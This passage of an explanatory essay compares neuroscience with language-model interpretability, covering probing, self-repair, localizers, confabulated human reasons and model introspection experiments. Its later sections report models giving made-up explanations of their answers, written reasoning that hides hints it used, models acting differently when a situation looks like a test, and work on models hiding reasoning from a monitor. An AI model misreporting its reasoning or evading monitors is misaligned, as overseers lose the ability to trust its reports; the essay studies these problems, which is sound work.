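| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation matches the real network in every column. Here the researchers knew which experiments would identify the correct explanation, but they usually don't know this for a large model.

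Features can be as ambiguous as circuits, since autoencoders often learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that such autoencoders shared 30% of their 131,000 features in one layer of Llama 3 8B. They conclude that researchers should treat these features as one useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

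How much it matters which explanation is right depends on what it is used for. If two explanations make the same predictions, both can be useful, and a developer may not care which is right. But explanations that agree on every input tested so far can disagree on the next one, and then the choice matters a great deal.

### Decodable but unused, damaged but working

Hu and colleagues pair examples from neuroscience and AI to show that researchers in both fields make the same mistakes. One mistake is to assume that a system uses any information that researchers can decode from it. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but in 2018 Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of these signals predicted how people categorised the objects. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode grammatical properties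 of a sentence even when the task they learned doesn't require those properties. The same year, Elazar and colleagues removed such properties from a model's activations and found that how accurately a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

Lesion studies should avoid this mistake because they test what happens without a part, but other parts can compensate and hide the damage, as happened in zebra finches, mice and language models. In language models, researchers call this self-repair, or the "hydra effect". Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying an ablation's measured effect by a fixed number. If later parts compensate for 20% of the damage on one prompt and 90% on another, a component that contributed equally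 to both will look eight times as important on the first.

### From observations to mechanisms

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for avoiding errors like these, along with a general warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The principles are easier to see with an example. Applied to a supposed Donkey Kong transistor, they would lead to questions like these:

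| Principle | Question about the transistor |
|---|---|
| Measurement affects the result | Would forcing it off, instead of on, stop the same game? |
| The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Should the explanation be about one transistor, or about the adder it belongs to? |
| Information may be present but unused | Does any other part of the chip depend on its signal? |
| Being necessary is different from having a known role | What operation does it carry out? |
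| Knowing the roles is different from knowing the organisation | How does the adder work with the registers and the decoder? |
| A good explanation should hold elsewhere | Does it also explain the transistor's effect on other games? |

Jonas and Kording used lesions to show that the transistor is necessary for one game, but they left the other questions open. Researchers learned more from the language model tests in the previous section. By swapping Texas for California, for example, they showed both that the answer depends on the "Texas" features and what those features contribute to it.

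Under the last principle, inconsistent results about single features can also be informative, because they may show that researchers need to describe the model at a coarser level. Some studies have found that the procedure a circuit follows stays much the same during training, and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry it out. Others have found that autoencoders with different features still cover much the same directions when researchers consider the features in groups.

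The principles are better for rejecting a weak explanation than for thinking of a good one. Following them would not have led Jonas and Kording to look for an adder.

### Which errors are cheaper to catch?

False discoveries are much easier to catch in an artificial network. A researcher can create a hundred copies of the network with random weights, but neuroscientists can't scan human brains with normal anatomy and random synapses. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is to analyse scans of resting people as though they had been doing a task, which is how researchers discovered the inflated rate of false positives in fMRI. Méloux and colleagues point out that some controls for a language model, such as randomly rotating its activations or re-randomising one block of layers, need at most one extra run.

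Researchers can also check fairly easily whether a model uses some information by removing it and running the model again. They can prevent self-repair by holding the later components at the values they had before the removal. Nobody can do this to all the cells downstream of a lesion in an animal.

Ruling out every competing explanation is harder. In the XOR network, researchers could enumerate the possible circuits. Qwen2.5-32B has 1.77 million artificial neurons, which form about 1.6 trillion pairs, and testing them all at 1,000 pairs a second would take 50 years. Testing every larger group is infeasible, so researchers need some idea of which combinations to try.

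Full access to a system doesn't give researchers an idea of how it might work. Neel Nanda and colleagues had no more complete data about their modular-addition network than Jonas and Kording had about the chip. But Nanda's team recognised sines and cosines in the network's activity, and already knew a rule of trigonometry by which these can be used to add.

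## Are people easier to understand for reasons other than measurement?

People already know a lot that helps them understand one another. They share the same kind of body and brain, the same evolutionary history and often a similar upbringing. Someone who has never seen a brain scan can usually guess why a colleague slammed a door. The guess is often good enough to predict what the colleague will do next, though it doesn't explain how neurons produced the behaviour.

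Brains may be less opaque than the difficulty of recording from them suggests, for two reasons. Neuroscientists find many functions in roughly the same places in almost everyone, so what they learn from one brain helps them understand the next. People can also say why they did something. An artificial network with neither advantage could be harder to understand than a brain, even though researchers can record everything in it.

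### How well do people predict each other?

Drivers cross junctions at speed because they expect strangers on the other road to stop at a red light, and they are nearly always right. People can make such predictions by imagining themselves in the other person's position, which psychologists call *simulation*. This works because the two brains are alike.

A lifetime of experience with other people helps much less when someone is hiding something. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AI developers often face a similar question, such as whether a model is behaving well only because the situation looks like a test.

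Language models learn from human writing, so people can predict some of their behaviour the way they predict other people's. But a model's abilities don't always go together as a person's do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected 19,000 examples in which people saw how someone answered one question and judged whether that person would get another right. These judgements followed consistent patterns, but language models' performance did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models of the time could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they got wrong.

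### Do functions have fixed places?

Before removing a tumour from the left side of a patient's brain, a surgeon knows roughly where the language areas are likely to be. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), virtually every healthy human brain has the same broad division of labour, with different networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about the physical world. Some people, however, process language mainly on the right, with no apparent disadvantage, and children who have lost a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop close to normally. The exact position of an area also varies enough between people that researchers often locate it in each volunteer with a short scan called a *localizer*.

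Because the brain's layout is so regular, even crude tools can produce findings that apply to other brains. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. Researchers later found similar effects in many other vertebrates, including people. Results from a single electrode let researchers predict something about an animal they hadn't yet studied, even though they didn't know how the region worked.

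Language models have some specialised parts too. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted the test that neuroscientists use to find a volunteer's language areas. They ran each model on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and looked for the units that responded most strongly to sentences. The units were the numbers in the residual stream after each layer, rather than MLP neurons. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of these, so the most selective 1% is about 1,300 units.

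The researchers then switched off that 1% and asked the models to continue "The quick brown fox". The damaged models produced gibberish, and one mostly repeated the word "fool". Models that had lost the same number of randomly chosen units still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", though one wrote "lamb" instead of "dog". Removing 0.125% of the language units noticeably lowered scores on three sets of language tests.

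People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking, but a model without its language units can't do any task given as text.

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared hard sums with easy ones. For social reasoning, they compared stories about a person with a false belief and stories about an out-of-date photograph. They found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models tested, and for social reasoning in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried the same localizers on 11 language models and five models that also handle images. Switching off the most active units generally hurt performance no more than switching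 off random ones. On one mathematics test, switching off the least active units hurt performance most. Units found using sums mattered more for social reasoning than units found using social stories.

These failures could mean that models have no separate parts for reasoning about sums and about people, or that the localizer is a poor way to find them. Han and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference. They tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is about 1,770 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B.

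Tasks that rely on the same network in people shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks that rely on different networks. To estimate each neuron's contribution, the researchers used attribution patching, which can be badly wrong, so they also tested its choices by changing the neurons' activations directly. When they disrupted the neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds:

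| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy, same kind of task | Loss of accuracy, other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, which might have produced the pattern. But GPT-2, which can process the words without being able to do the reasoning, showed only a division between language and everything else. The comparison with the brain is less certain, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a scanner. The researchers assigned these to brain networks based on what each network generally does.

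Large models therefore seem to have a division of labour somewhat like the brain's, and the six models resembled one another in which tasks shared neurons. But they have no fixed place for each function. The neurons for different kinds of reasoning are mixed in the same middle and late layers. Their order within a layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs and the sum is the same in any order, so neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Few neurons have counterparts in other models even when researchers match them by what they respond to. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models.

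Brains have an advantage here because findings about a location in one brain help researchers interpret the same location in another. This advantage matters less than it seems, since researchers can run a new search on each model with a modest amount of computing.

A brain is also harder to rearrange. Its long-distance fibres are mostly in place early in life, and a neuron in one region can't move its axon to another. Someone with electrodes in the regions that respond to fear might learn to be less afraid, but they probably couldn't hide their fear from a neuroscientist by moving it to a different part of the brain. By contrast, further training can change the activations in a model that a probe relies on while leaving the model's behaviour much the same. The fixed fibres don't fully explain this difference, though, because an artificial network's connections are fixed too, and training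 changes only their strengths.

### Asking people for their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made famous an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts that the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

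Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people rely on general ideas about what influences people, and these ideas are sometimes right. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as its participants, so in such cases asking the participants was no more informative than asking an outsider.

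Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right. The shoppers had probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected only the order of the comparisons, and a shopper could truthfully deny having chosen a pair because it was on the right.

This objection doesn't apply to *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed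 something, the figure was no more than 26%.

The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he actually picked wasn't wearing any. BPS Research Digest reports that these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices, and that later interviews indicated that participants weren't just being polite. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. They later switched jams and teas that shoppers had tasted or smelled, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. The experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be made up, although people would presumably notice if someone switched their house or their job.

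The most striking made-up explanations come from people whose surgeons had cut the fibres between the two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In these patients, each hemisphere sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left one can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. He then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it made up a reason for the shovel.

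Asking people about themselves is still useful. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts, such as what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. An optician, for example, can prescribe glasses by asking which lens looks clearer. People are much less reliable when they explain what caused their judgements.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Language models also invent explanations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have added two numbers by the schoolbook method. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test similar to the stockings experiment, giving models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and gave plausible reasons for doing so. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern.

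Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models acknowledged using planted hints in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

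Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models then had much more trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Models can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the 25% and 39% probably understate how informative written reasoning is on harder tasks. But as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, fewer tasks will require it.

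### Can a model report its own internal state?

A person knows whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, which means knowing something about oneself that an outsider can't work out as easily. Researchers can test whether a model has it by comparing the model's reports with an outsider's guesses, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.

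The results have been mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of what the first one did. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues studied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model can appear to know its own temperature after writing a sentence, but another model that reads the same sentence can estimate it just as well. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

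Researchers can test a model's reports more directly by changing its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, then steered their internal state towards a particular concept and asked whether they noticed anything.

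With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. The commercial models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same steering didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain its reports.

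Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he also added the direction for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it tended to answer that the word was intentional. The model apparently checked its earlier internal state to determine whether it had meant to say the word.

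In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected injections up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. In one setting, the steered model also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

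In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even the detection is introspection. They added a condition in which they made the prompt strange but left the activations alone. Three open models couldn't reliably distinguish a strange prompt from altered activations. A model may therefore be able to detect that something is odd without any special ability to monitor its own state. This doesn't contradict the other results, but it makes them weaker evidence of introspection.

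Researchers might be unable to settle this in a person, but they can look inside a model for the mechanism that detects injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features in later layers make the model answer no when asked whether it notices an injection. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on many of the same gates. Before its later training, the model lacked this mechanism and claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Adding a single learned vector to the finished model raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms. The model had evidently been detecting many injections that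 it didn't report.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) found an even wider gap between a model's state and its report. The researchers injected a "pain" state that changed the model's behaviour. A decoder could detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But when simply asked, the model didn't report the state more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Reading the activations was therefore a better way to tell whether the state was present than asking the model.

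Researchers can also check people's reports in a similar way. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex made patients want to move, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved when their muscles had been inactive. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but denied it. These experiments are as revealing as Lindsey's, but researchers can rarely do them. With a model, they can test hundreds of concepts at every layer and then trace how the model produced each report.

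### Should AI have to be more transparent than people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it may seem unfair to demand a full explanation from a machine if people often don't know why they made a decision. They worried that regulators overestimated how transparent human decision-makers are and so set an unrealistically high standard for algorithms. A judge justifies a sentence by citing the facts and the law, and nobody asks for a record of the judge's neural activity. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithms should give the same kind of justification, in terms of goals and reasons rather than internal machinery. A stricter rule could also do harm, for example by keeping a hospital from using a more accurate test.

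Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, including in automated transport. A 2018 experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues helps to show why. They put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign. If a human driver made this mistake, "the driver thought it was a speed limit sign" would usually be enough of an explanation, because other people know roughly which signs a person could confuse. They don't know which signs the classifier could confuse, so they need to know more about how it works to predict when it will fail again.

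Zerilli and colleagues are right that people's explanations are a poor benchmark. But the fact that people invent reasons doesn't make a model's invented reasons any more useful to someone refused a loan. A model used by several banks could also repeat a prejudiced loan officer's mistake with millions of applicants, whereas the officer might see a few thousand in a career.

A higher standard can also be easier to meet. A bank that suspects its model discriminates by neighbourhood can run the same application twice, changing only the address. This test is harder to run on a loan officer, who would probably remember the first version when reading the second.
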